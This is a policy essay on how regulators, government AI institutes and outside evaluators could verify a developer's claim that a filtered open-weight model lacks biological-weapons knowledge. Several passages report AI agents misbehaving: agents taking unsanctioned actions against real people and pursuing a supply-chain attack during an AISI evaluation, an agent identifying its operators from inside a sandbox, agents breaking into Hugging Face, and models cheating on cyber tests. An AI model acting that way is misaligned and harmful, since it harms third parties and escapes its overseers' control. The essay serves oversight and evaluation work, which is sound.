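The later agreement for METR's embedded team limits redactions to narrow categories, which should help. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training as trade secrets, and these could easily include exactly how a data filter works.

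### Checking a data filter from the inside

An evaluator checking a data filter would need the same records as a document reviewer, plus enough access to trace the finished weights back to the data and to retrain the model. Someone on the team would also have to know the dangerous subject well enough to recognise what the filter had missed.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic probably has enough access to do most of this. Training data is not on the list of excluded categories, and staff may answer questions freely. The team may not see the model's architecture, which should matter little for checking which documents were used in training. It could hinder retraining, though, unless Anthropic supplied a tool that retrained the model without revealing its design. But METR's expertise is in autonomous AI systems rather than virology. SecureBio knows the biology but has the lowest tier of access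 and is reviewing a chapter of a report. Anthropic could solve this by raising SecureBio's tier, which it says it will consider after the current review, or by letting the two organisations work on the question together.

None of OpenAI's four agreements would cover a filter, so the evaluators could miss one that didn't work at all. The company says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. They test whether a model tries to do harm and whether anyone would notice, not whether it lacks the ability. Apollo will receive training data relevant to subversion, and METR will study one run of reinforcement learning, which takes place long after a developer has chosen the documents for the model's original training. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of behaviour.

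A new agreement could fix this with existing kinds of access. OpenAI already says it can provide source code and training data, and it has offered Apollo and Transluce the computing they need for their own tests. The agreement would have to define the task as trying to disprove a claim that the model lacks a capability, let the evaluator choose its own samples and retraining methods, and require publication of what it took to recover the capability. For a small open-weight model such as the filtered one, the work should take weeks rather than months, because the evaluator can test the weights elsewhere and needs to work inside the developer only to examine the data and training records.

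### Laws that call for outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI chose these arrangements, and either could end them. The White House accord both have signed is also voluntary. A few laws and bills would make outside evaluation depend less on developers' goodwill.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test models that pose systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Few laboratories can test for removed knowledge, so the second exception could be important.

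The code would probably not apply to the filtered model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At six operations per parameter for each token, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of that threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models, but a rule based on training size rests on the assumption that small models are harmless. That assumption is usually sensible, but it means that nobody has to check a small model whose safety depends entirely on its filter.

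Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. Whether it helps to verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on what auditors have to do. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its written procedures could confirm that the developer ran a filter without learning how much dangerous knowledge the model has.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal with evaluators. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside scrutiny, but if they could choose among certifiers, they would have had the same reason as the Gujarat factories to choose a lenient one. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to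 report misconduct. Registration alone may not achieve much, since official certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

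## Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test AI models themselves. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the United States soon created its own institute, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce its legal power to test models. So far the British and American institutes have mostly measured what the most capable models can do. Checking a developer's claim that it removed a capability is a different task and requires different access.

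### The American institute

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

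NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The centre is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That wording gives it less reason to examine a model whose developer says the risk is absent than one that has done something alarming.

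Under its mandate, the centre is also the industry's main contact in government and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly mixed duties before Congress split it in 1974. CAISI's conflict of interest is milder because it doesn't license anything, but a finding that an American model is dangerous could give foreign governments a reason to regulate that model.

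The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later that year tested one model from each company jointly with AISI. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements. The institute, then called CAISI, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes a tester less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. NIST lists the Departments of Defense and Energy, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health among those represented on the centre's taskforce.

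The public now learns little from this work. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked the White House to let the centre continue publishing, and pointed to its earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November, the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

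The US government has still published assessments of some foreign models, but not of the American models it has tested most recently. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the order, and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July.

The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The Commerce Department hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber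 Director. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

The critics worry about r, the chance that a tester reports what it finds, and here r depends on who receives the report. The centre might tell the White House everything and the public nothing. Officials would then have good evidence, but outsiders could not tell a clean test from a suppressed one or from no test at all, so they would not have even a null result. A law could make the centre's position more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in June, that would establish the centre by statute and authorise its funding.

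### Secret benchmarks under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and developers take part voluntarily. According to Senator Ted Budd, it directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

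A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is long for AI testing, given that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would be plenty of time to retrain the filtered 7-billion-parameter model, since a full run of the published attack takes about ten chip-hours.

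But the order would not apply to that model. It covers only cyber capabilities, and it gives officials extra time with models that score high. A developer that says it built a model without a dangerous capability expects the model to score low. If it does, it would fall below the threshold and the developer would receive no request for access, even if a little retraining could restore the capability.

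Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also writes rules and applies them, but it publishes its rules, takes comments on them and has an advisory committee that reads the staff's work. This lets outsiders find errors in the standard, which nobody without a security clearance can do for the NSA's benchmark.

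There is a good argument for some secrecy, since Volkswagen showed that a company can cheat on a test it knows in advance. But the NSA could still publish the kinds of skill it measures and withhold the tasks, much as the EPA's inspector general advised for car tests. Under the order, the NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might not learn which of its precautions had failed.

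Liu proposes a separate assessor, drawn from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would address pressure from developers better than it would address the problem that prompted Liu's proposal, because the centres already work for the agencies whose standard they would be checking. A centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, that its benchmark is wrong.

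Reuters adds that CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The administration has not disclosed the August 2026 framework, so outsiders cannot tell how the centre's unclassified tests fit with the NSA's secret ones or what happens when a model does badly.

### Britain's institute and its lack of powers

AISI publishes far more, with dozens of reports from 2026 listed on its website. Many name the model tested and describe unflattering behaviour. The reports cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, attempts to break safeguards, and whether models would sabotage safety research. In July 2026 AISI also described tests of the internal monitoring systems at leading AI companies, which require closer cooperation than testing a finished model.

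AISI chooses which systems to test, and said in 2024 that it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that AISI would probably never test a 7-billion-parameter model, however dangerous the knowledge left out of it might be. AISI does test larger open-weight models after release. It reported in 2026 that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

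AISI has no legal right to see any model. *Guardrails for Growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract skilled people, according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). The committee took evidence from developers and former employees. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them.

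The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Among them are the lack of powers to obtain models, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and poor protection against releases that nobody can reverse. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to:

- require independent verification of a safety claim
- pause high-risk training and testing
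- delay or forbid a release
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control

Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division would let AISI remain a research body, which probably helps it recruit. However, developers may share less with an institute whose findings can stop a product, and the new legal powers would have to make up for any goodwill that AISI lost.

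The select committee's proposals suit a claim that a model was built without a dangerous capability better than the American order does, because their starting point is the developer's claim rather than a high score. Developers would have to substantiate their claims and give evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to the system would trigger a new assessment. But these duties would apply only to "designated high-risk systems". Someone would have to designate a small model as high-risk because its safety depended on a filter, which would be awkward before anyone had tested the filter. The committee can also only recommend these duties, and until Parliament acts, a developer that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sending it models.

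### The European Union's power to test

The European Union, unlike Britain, has the legal power to demand access to a model for testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the office's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

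The Commission does not seem to have announced any evaluation under this power in the four months since the power became enforceable. That is a short time, and a power can influence companies without being used, as the NRC's ability to run its own experiments may have influenced Westinghouse. But a developer will take the threat of an evaluation less seriously if it doubts that the AI Office has the people and equipment to run a difficult test.

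The filtered model would probably fall outside this power too. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ arithmetic operations in training as a rough sign that a language model counts as general-purpose at all, and training a model like O'Brien and colleagues' took about a quarter of that. The rules in London, Washington and Brussels all focus on the largest models.

### AISI's accident

A state tester must also be competent, and AISI's record in 2026 is mixed. AISI wrote in an incident report that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. A later investigation looked at why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed them with new controls. On 1 October it described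 the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

In April AISI had reported a warning sign from an experiment with an AI agent called OpenClaw, which it had confined to a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer system. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name from inside the sandbox, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not attack anyone.

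The accident does not show that governments are worse at this than companies, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation the same summer. AISI also found the problem and published an account of it, as one would want a tester with a high r to do. Still, a government that asks developers to hand over unrestricted models has to be able to contain them, and an institute that depends on voluntary access can lose it after one bad accident.

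The filtered model, which has 7 billion parameters and no training as an agent, is unlikely to attack anyone by itself. But if AISI managed to restore the model's knowledge of virology, the institute would have to guard the retrained copy and the exact retraining method, and decide how much of the method to publish.

### The test that models solved at once

AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier AISI simulations, it contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

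The model started on a computer with access to the network but no password. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber says the institute had planned to use the test for several months.

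AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened cyber range between 10 and 13 November, and the model succeeded in every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
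|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

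The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. A router was set up wrongly and AISI missed the error in its checks, so the models could reach internal servers from the start. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and there was no security team to detect the attack. The models lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The NCSC therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

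AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right for the network the models attacked, since better software, a larger budget or human help might have improved their performance. The results do not show how the models would have performed on the network AISI meant to build, and AISI plans to correct the router and test again.

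### What Zero Energy implies for null results

AISI found the capability, but Zero Energy shows how easily a tester could have reported a false null result. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successful runs took 42.6 hours or longer. A tester that stopped each run after 36 hours would have recorded most of the eleven as failures, and might have reported that the model usually could not do the task. Earlier in 2026, AISI had found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears.

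A tester can also miss a capability by stopping after too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. A tester who runs it twelve times has a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) of seeing only failures. An attacker who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Sixty straight failures would almost rule out a success rate that high, and at GPT-6 Astra's median price they would cost about $26,000, which a government institute can pay. Even then, a better method that the tester had not tried might work.

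AISI's failed forecast is a more serious warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, and AISI's experts could not tell how close a model that could solve it was. A successor released about two months later solved it in every completed run. A null result on one model is poor evidence about the next. DeepMind had expected its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro to cover new models for up to four months. A regulator that had applied Sol's null result to its successors for that long would have been wrong after about two months.

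Designed inability should do better here, because the model fails for a reason besides its general weakness. A more capable successor trained on data with the same filter would still need a source of virology knowledge. But a published model can become easier to attack even if it stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker's main expense to be finding good data and expert help. AI agents that can plan experiments and build their own tools may do some of that work for a few hundred dollars. In October AISI published a study of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from a published description, which raises the same worry. An estimate of the recovery cost that a regulator accepts in 2026 may therefore be too high by 2028.

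AISI, a security company and the NCSC all helped design the router or review its design, and the models still got further at the start than anyone had planned. An expert report of looking for a way in and finding none is also a null result. A developer's assurance that its staff could not restore a removed capability deserves the same caution, even when the staff are skilled and honest.

Tests can also raise false alarms, which the earlier calculations assumed never happens. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A filtered model with web access might look up an answer that it could not have produced alone. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the developer's claim. The tester should cut off web access if the developer claims only that the model lacks the knowledge, but should allow it if the developer claims that the model cannot help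 someone make a weapon, because real users will have web access.

### How close this comes to confirmatory testing

The AI institutes resemble the NRC in some respects. They do not depend on the developers' revenue, and they use their own tests. Like the ROSA tests of the AP600, Zero Energy was an entirely separate experiment, so a flaw in OpenAI's cyber tests would not have carried over into it.

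| Body | How it gets access | What it examines | What it publishes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | Little since June 2026 | No |
| NSA, under the executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Cyber capabilities | Benchmark and threshold are secret | No |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Capabilities, safeguards and behaviour | Many reports | No |
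| EU AI Office | Legal power | Compliance and systemic risks | No evaluation announced | Yes |
| NRC | Condition of a licence | The safety claims in an application | Reports without trade secrets | Yes |

The two institutes that do most of the testing do not decide whether a model is released. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before OpenAI released it in mid-November, and published the results on 1 December. OpenAI told reporters that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for wider access. AISI's findings may have influenced these measures, but no rule required OpenAI to wait for them. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister had the findings before he gave a speech on controlling AI on 30 November.

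The institutes also seldom start from a developer's claim. In its AP1000 tests, the NRC looked for the point at which Westinghouse's claim stopped holding. AISI and CAISI test how much a model can do, usually when the developer has not claimed that a capability is absent. Their results can contradict such a claim, but they do not measure how much work it would take to restore a removed capability.

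No published agreement appears to give CAISI or AISI what it would need to test a claim that a model was built without a dangerous capability. CAISI's announcement of May 2026 mentions early access, reduced safeguards and classified testing, but not training data, records of what a developer filtered out, or permission to retrain the weights. AISI says its partnership with Microsoft, from the same month, covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on resilience. The full agreements may go further, and an institute with a good relationship with a developer could ask for more. No institute seems to have publicly confirmed a commercial developer's claim of this kind. AISI's studies of data filtering come closest, but its researchers were testing models they had helped to build.

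Without the developer's permission, AISI could retrain a filtered open-weight model only after the developer publishes the weights, which would be too late to influence the release.

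## Dividing the tests for one filtered model

The developer of the filtered 7-billion-parameter model seems to make a single claim, that the model cannot help with biological weapons because it never learned the subject. In practice a regulator would have to accept six separate claims before crediting the model with that inability:

1. The file that the developer wants to publish came from training on the filtered data.
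2. The filter missed little.
3. The model shows no knowledge of the subject, even when skilled testers try to bring it out.
4. Restoring the knowledge would cost more than a stated sum.
5. Documents or tools given to the model do not make up for the missing knowledge.
6. Later versions will have the same inability.

No single body has everything it needs to test all six. The developer has the training data, government scientists know secret details about weapons, and independent evaluators can look for mistakes without wanting the model to pass. The table shows one way to divide the work. No regulator has adopted it, and it assumes the developer sends the weights to the outside testers before publishing them.

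| Claim | Test | What it takes, and who has it | Who tests first | Who repeats the test | What stays unknown without the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file came from the filtered data | Check the training records against saved versions of the model, and rerun short stretches of training | Data, code and saved versions (developer); large computers (developer, institute) | Independent evaluator working inside the developer | Government institute, on stretches it chooses | Whether the evaluator overlooked false or incomplete records |
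| The filter missed little | Read random samples, and search all the data with a second filter | Data (developer); biologists (all three); secret lists of threats, for staff with clearance (institute) | Developer | Independent evaluator, with the institute's help on secret threats | Subjects the developer forgot both to remove and to look for |
| The model shows no such knowledge | Ask unpublished questions in several formats, and alter the model's internal signals | Weights, and an unfiltered model for comparison (developer); new questions (each tester writes its own) | Developer | Independent evaluator | Whether the developer withheld results or asked the wrong questions |
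| Restoring it costs more than a stated sum | Retrain with more and more data until the knowledge returns | Weights (developer); biology papers and modest computing (all three); more dangerous texts, for staff with clearance (institute) | Developer | Government institute | Whether better data or settings make recovery cheaper |
| Documents and tools do not supply it | Compare people who have papers alone with people who have papers and the model | Weights (developer); volunteers and biologists (evaluators, universities) | Independent evaluator | Government institute, using a retrained copy | Whether retraining and documents together defeat the safeguard |
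| Later versions keep the inability | Compare file fingerprints, and test again after a change | New weights and a list of changes (developer) | Developer | The same outside testers | Changes that the developer thought too small to mention |

The developer usually tests the model first because it has to prove its claim and can fix a bad filter before anyone else spends time on testing. An outsider should make the first check of the training records, because a developer adds no evidence by vouching for its own records.

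### Tracing the file to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outsider to check which data produced a model. It works in four steps:

1. Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. The fingerprint determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it reads the documents. Changing a single document would change the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset later that fits the same model.
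2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model.
3. The outsider checks whether each saved copy does unusually well on the text it read just before the save, because models briefly overfit to recent text. A 1 per cent sample of the text is enough.
4. The outsider reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one ends close to the next saved copy.

The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting the reruns in the last step. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours to train one model, so the tests would take about 200 chip-hours and cost about $800 at $4 per chip-hour. Rerunning 1,000 of the roughly 131,000 training steps would cost nearly $500. But Choi and colleagues tried their method only on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

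A developer would have to plan for this before training starts. Even then, the method is better at showing that the developer used the data it declared than at showing that it used nothing else. Choi and colleagues could detect extra programming code equal to 5 per cent of the text in one stretch, but they admit that smaller additions can escape detection. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining attack contain about 150 million tokens, less than 0.03 per cent of the tokens used to train each model. A developer could spread that many through the training data with little risk of discovery. For a filtered model, a regulator wants proof that the developer did *not* use a given dataset. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists providing such proof as a problem for future research.

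An institute with serious doubts could train the whole model again for about $63,000 to see how much biology a model learns from the declared data. The result wouldn't be identical to the developer's model, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic add up. But if the developer's model did much better on biology questions, it was probably trained on undeclared data as well. Choi and colleagues point out that a government could not do this for every model without spending as much on computing as all the developers combined.

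For an open-weight model, testing the file directly can make up for some of this uncertainty. If the model learned anything from secret biology texts, good questions or a little retraining should reveal it. But if nobody has traced the file to its data, the regulator should treat the claim as one of inability found by testing, and start with less confidence that the knowledge is absent.

### What a sample of documents can show

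An auditor can check the filter by reading a random sample of the documents it kept. Suppose the auditor reads n documents and finds none that is hazardous. If a share s of the collection were hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − s)ⁿ. The largest share that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that the filter missed, and for 3,000 documents it is about 0.1 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues started with about 410 million documents for the main part of training. If 400 million remained after filtering, 0.1 per cent would be 400,000 hazardous documents, about 16 times the 24,453 papers in their retraining attack.

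To reduce the bound to about the number of those papers, the auditor would have to read about 50,000 documents without finding a hazardous one. At two minutes each, that would take one person about a year. A bound of 1,000 documents would require a clean sample of 1.2 million. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every hazardous document. If the auditor overlooks one in five, the bound from a clean sample of 3,000 rises from 400,000 hazardous documents to 500,000.

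The true number may be much lower, and a clean sample is still useful. The most lenient filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.94 per cent of the documents, so a random sample of 3,000 from the unfiltered collection should contain about 28 that the filter would remove. Finding none in a sample of the filtered data would be good evidence that the developer ran the filter, which an outsider could not otherwise assume.

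The developer's own accuracy figures can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues report that their word list caught about 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. Most of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The set included web pages only because the word list had already flagged them, so the test couldn't measure how many hazardous web pages the list missed. Measuring that would require checking documents the list had let through.

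The auditor would find more with a second filter than by reading documents at random. It could run its own word list and classifier over the whole collection and have biologists read the documents that the two filters judged differently, though both filters would miss a danger that nobody had thought of. The original filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about $11,500 at $4 per chip per hour, so an evaluator with a modest budget could afford a second filter. A government institute could add terms from secret threat assessments, but it would have to search the data on its own secure computers, because sharing its word list with the developer could reveal what officials are worried about.

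### Testing the file itself

A tester who retrains the model sees directly how quickly the knowledge returns, whatever slipped through the filter. If an auditor knows only that at most 400,000 documents got through, they can't tell whether that many would teach the model anything useful.

Almost any laboratory could afford the test. The published attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so at $4 an hour per chip a tester would pay at most about $136 a run and could try 100 combinations of data and settings for about $14,000. Getting suitable data is harder. Researchers can apply for the fairly harmless biology papers used in the published attack. If the developer claims to have removed something more dangerous, a university laboratory may not be able to collect the right texts and probably shouldn't try. This is the main reason to have a government institute repeat the test. Other laboratories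 could still run the harmless version, which would reveal any mistake in the developer's settings.

Retraining can't fully replace the data check, because it tests only the subjects that the tester's papers and questions cover. If the developer and the institute both forgot plant diseases, the model could pass every retraining test and still know a lot about how to destroy a harvest. Someone who read the training data might notice the material on plant diseases.

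The form of the questions also affects the result. In tests without retraining, the strictly filtered model answered 35 per cent of the harder-to-guess multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent for the unfiltered model and 25 per cent for guessing. When each model had to rate every answer separately, the filtered model scored 24 per cent and the unfiltered one 36 per cent. The filtered model's multiple-choice score suggests that it kept some knowledge or had learned to exploit clues in the choices.

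O'Brien and colleagues published both. They also tested whether the model might have scored low only because the filter had removed so many biology quizzes that the model was bad at answering them. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by only about two percentage points. A second tester should repeat this check, because a model that is merely bad at quizzes could look safe.

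### Documents, tools and later versions

The claim that documents don't supply the missing knowledge is the most likely to be false, because a filtered model can still use papers in its prompt. An honest developer would withdraw this claim or add a stronger safeguard than those tested so far.

This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find dangerous papers with a search tool could just read them, so the model may add little. But a novice may not understand the papers, and a model that explains them or helps when an experiment goes wrong could still be useful. A quiz about an abstract can't show whether the model helps in this way. A better test would give harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of volunteers, one with the papers and one with the papers and the model.

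For later versions, the regulator needs a list of events that require new tests. AISI retests a system after significant changes, such as the addition of web search, further training for a specialist field or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also retests after outside advances, such as new software for running AI agents.

Outside advances can lower the recovery cost, so credit for filtering should have an expiry date. An expiry date can't undo the release of an open-weight model, so the developer of one should also make sure the recovery cost it measured is well above the minimum the regulator accepts.

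### How published proposals divide the work

To choose who develops a test, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest asking first who could create it and then which of those bodies should. On the second question, they consider speed, independence and whether a public body would notice if a test didn't work. They describe four arrangements: a government institute creates the test alone, hires experts to help, pays others to create it independently, or leaves the work to the AI company.

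Their examples match much of the table. They choose government institutes to test whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work may need classified information and extensive access to the model. In the table, the institute likewise repeats the retraining test. They recommend that public bodies pay several outside groups to study whether public information from a model helps people with biological weapons, which fits the choice of an independent evaluator to compare the volunteers. They also think that test creators for an open-weight model need the same access as those who might misuse it, including the ability to retrain it.

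The differences arise partly because Thurnherr and colleagues discuss who should create tests, while the table covers who should run them. The developer goes first on retraining because it needs some evidence before it can apply, and its result is easy to check once the institute has the weights. Thurnherr and colleagues might object to this order, but their own standard is whether anyone would notice a bad test. By that standard, outsiders are needed more urgently for the training data than for retraining, because a mistake in the data could stay hidden for years.

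*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors get more access, spend more time and try harder to rule out deception. The paper's cost estimates are rough and cover a whole audit.

| Level | What auditors see of the training | What they could say about the filter | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about it | Little beyond what the developer says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
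| 2, moderate | Parts of the data and samples of the logs | Whether a sample looks clean and the developer's tests can be repeated | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All the data, with proof of how the company used it | Whether the file came from the filtered data, unless the deception is very sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All the data, with records that reveal tampering | The same, even if the company tries hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

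The scheme supports several choices in the table. Auditors at the second level repeat some of the company's tests and can hire biosafety specialists. At the third level, someone other than the company must pay them. At the fourth, several teams check the evidence using different tools and sources, to keep their errors independent.

The levels fit a small open-weight model less well. They are based on the assumption that a model's weights are hard to get, so white-box access comes only at the third level, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls at least very difficult today. An open-weight developer can provide the weights immediately, so testers can retrain the model long before anyone can prove where it came from. Audits are also disproportionately expensive for such a model. O'Brien and colleagues had $476,000 of computing for all their original training runs, about the price of one first-level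 audit. A regulator would learn more about the filtered model from $14,000 of retraining than from an audit that took the training data on trust.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also gives governments a smaller part, with private auditors doing most of the work under public supervision. Its reasons are that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the industry, and that putting all oversight in one institution would be risky. These are good reasons not to have a government institute test all six claims, but they are weaker for tests that need secret or dangerous texts. The paper's fourth level would also probably require government involvement for access to national security information.

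### If the weights stay closed

If the developer instead keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own interface, ordinary users can't retrain it unless the developer sells that service. The amount of retraining needed to restore the capability then matters mainly if someone steals the weights. Because of that risk, Thurnherr and colleagues advise testing some closed models as if they were open. The developer can also screen requests and withdraw the model, so the regulator depends less on the filter and can correct a mistake.

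Documents and tools become more important because the developer may connect the model to web search long after the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a change in tools, filters or memory can make an audit out of date even when the model is the same. But the developer can also decide which documents reach the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a database of sensitive papers that only trusted users can access. The tester would then have to check the developer's access rules as well as the model.

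Outsiders also can't tell from the test alone whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. If the weights are open, anyone can check by comparing fingerprints of the weights. For a closed model, auditors at the second level of the scheme would record statistical patterns in the tested model's answers and look for the same patterns in the public service. Repeating the test unannounced would also help, since a developer could otherwise use the filtered model only during the test.

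The biggest change is that a laboratory needs the developer's permission to repeat the retraining test on a closed model, whereas any laboratory with suitable papers can retrain an open one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that outside evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without permission risk legal threats or losing their access. The developer of a closed model could therefore choose both who runs the test first and who repeats it.

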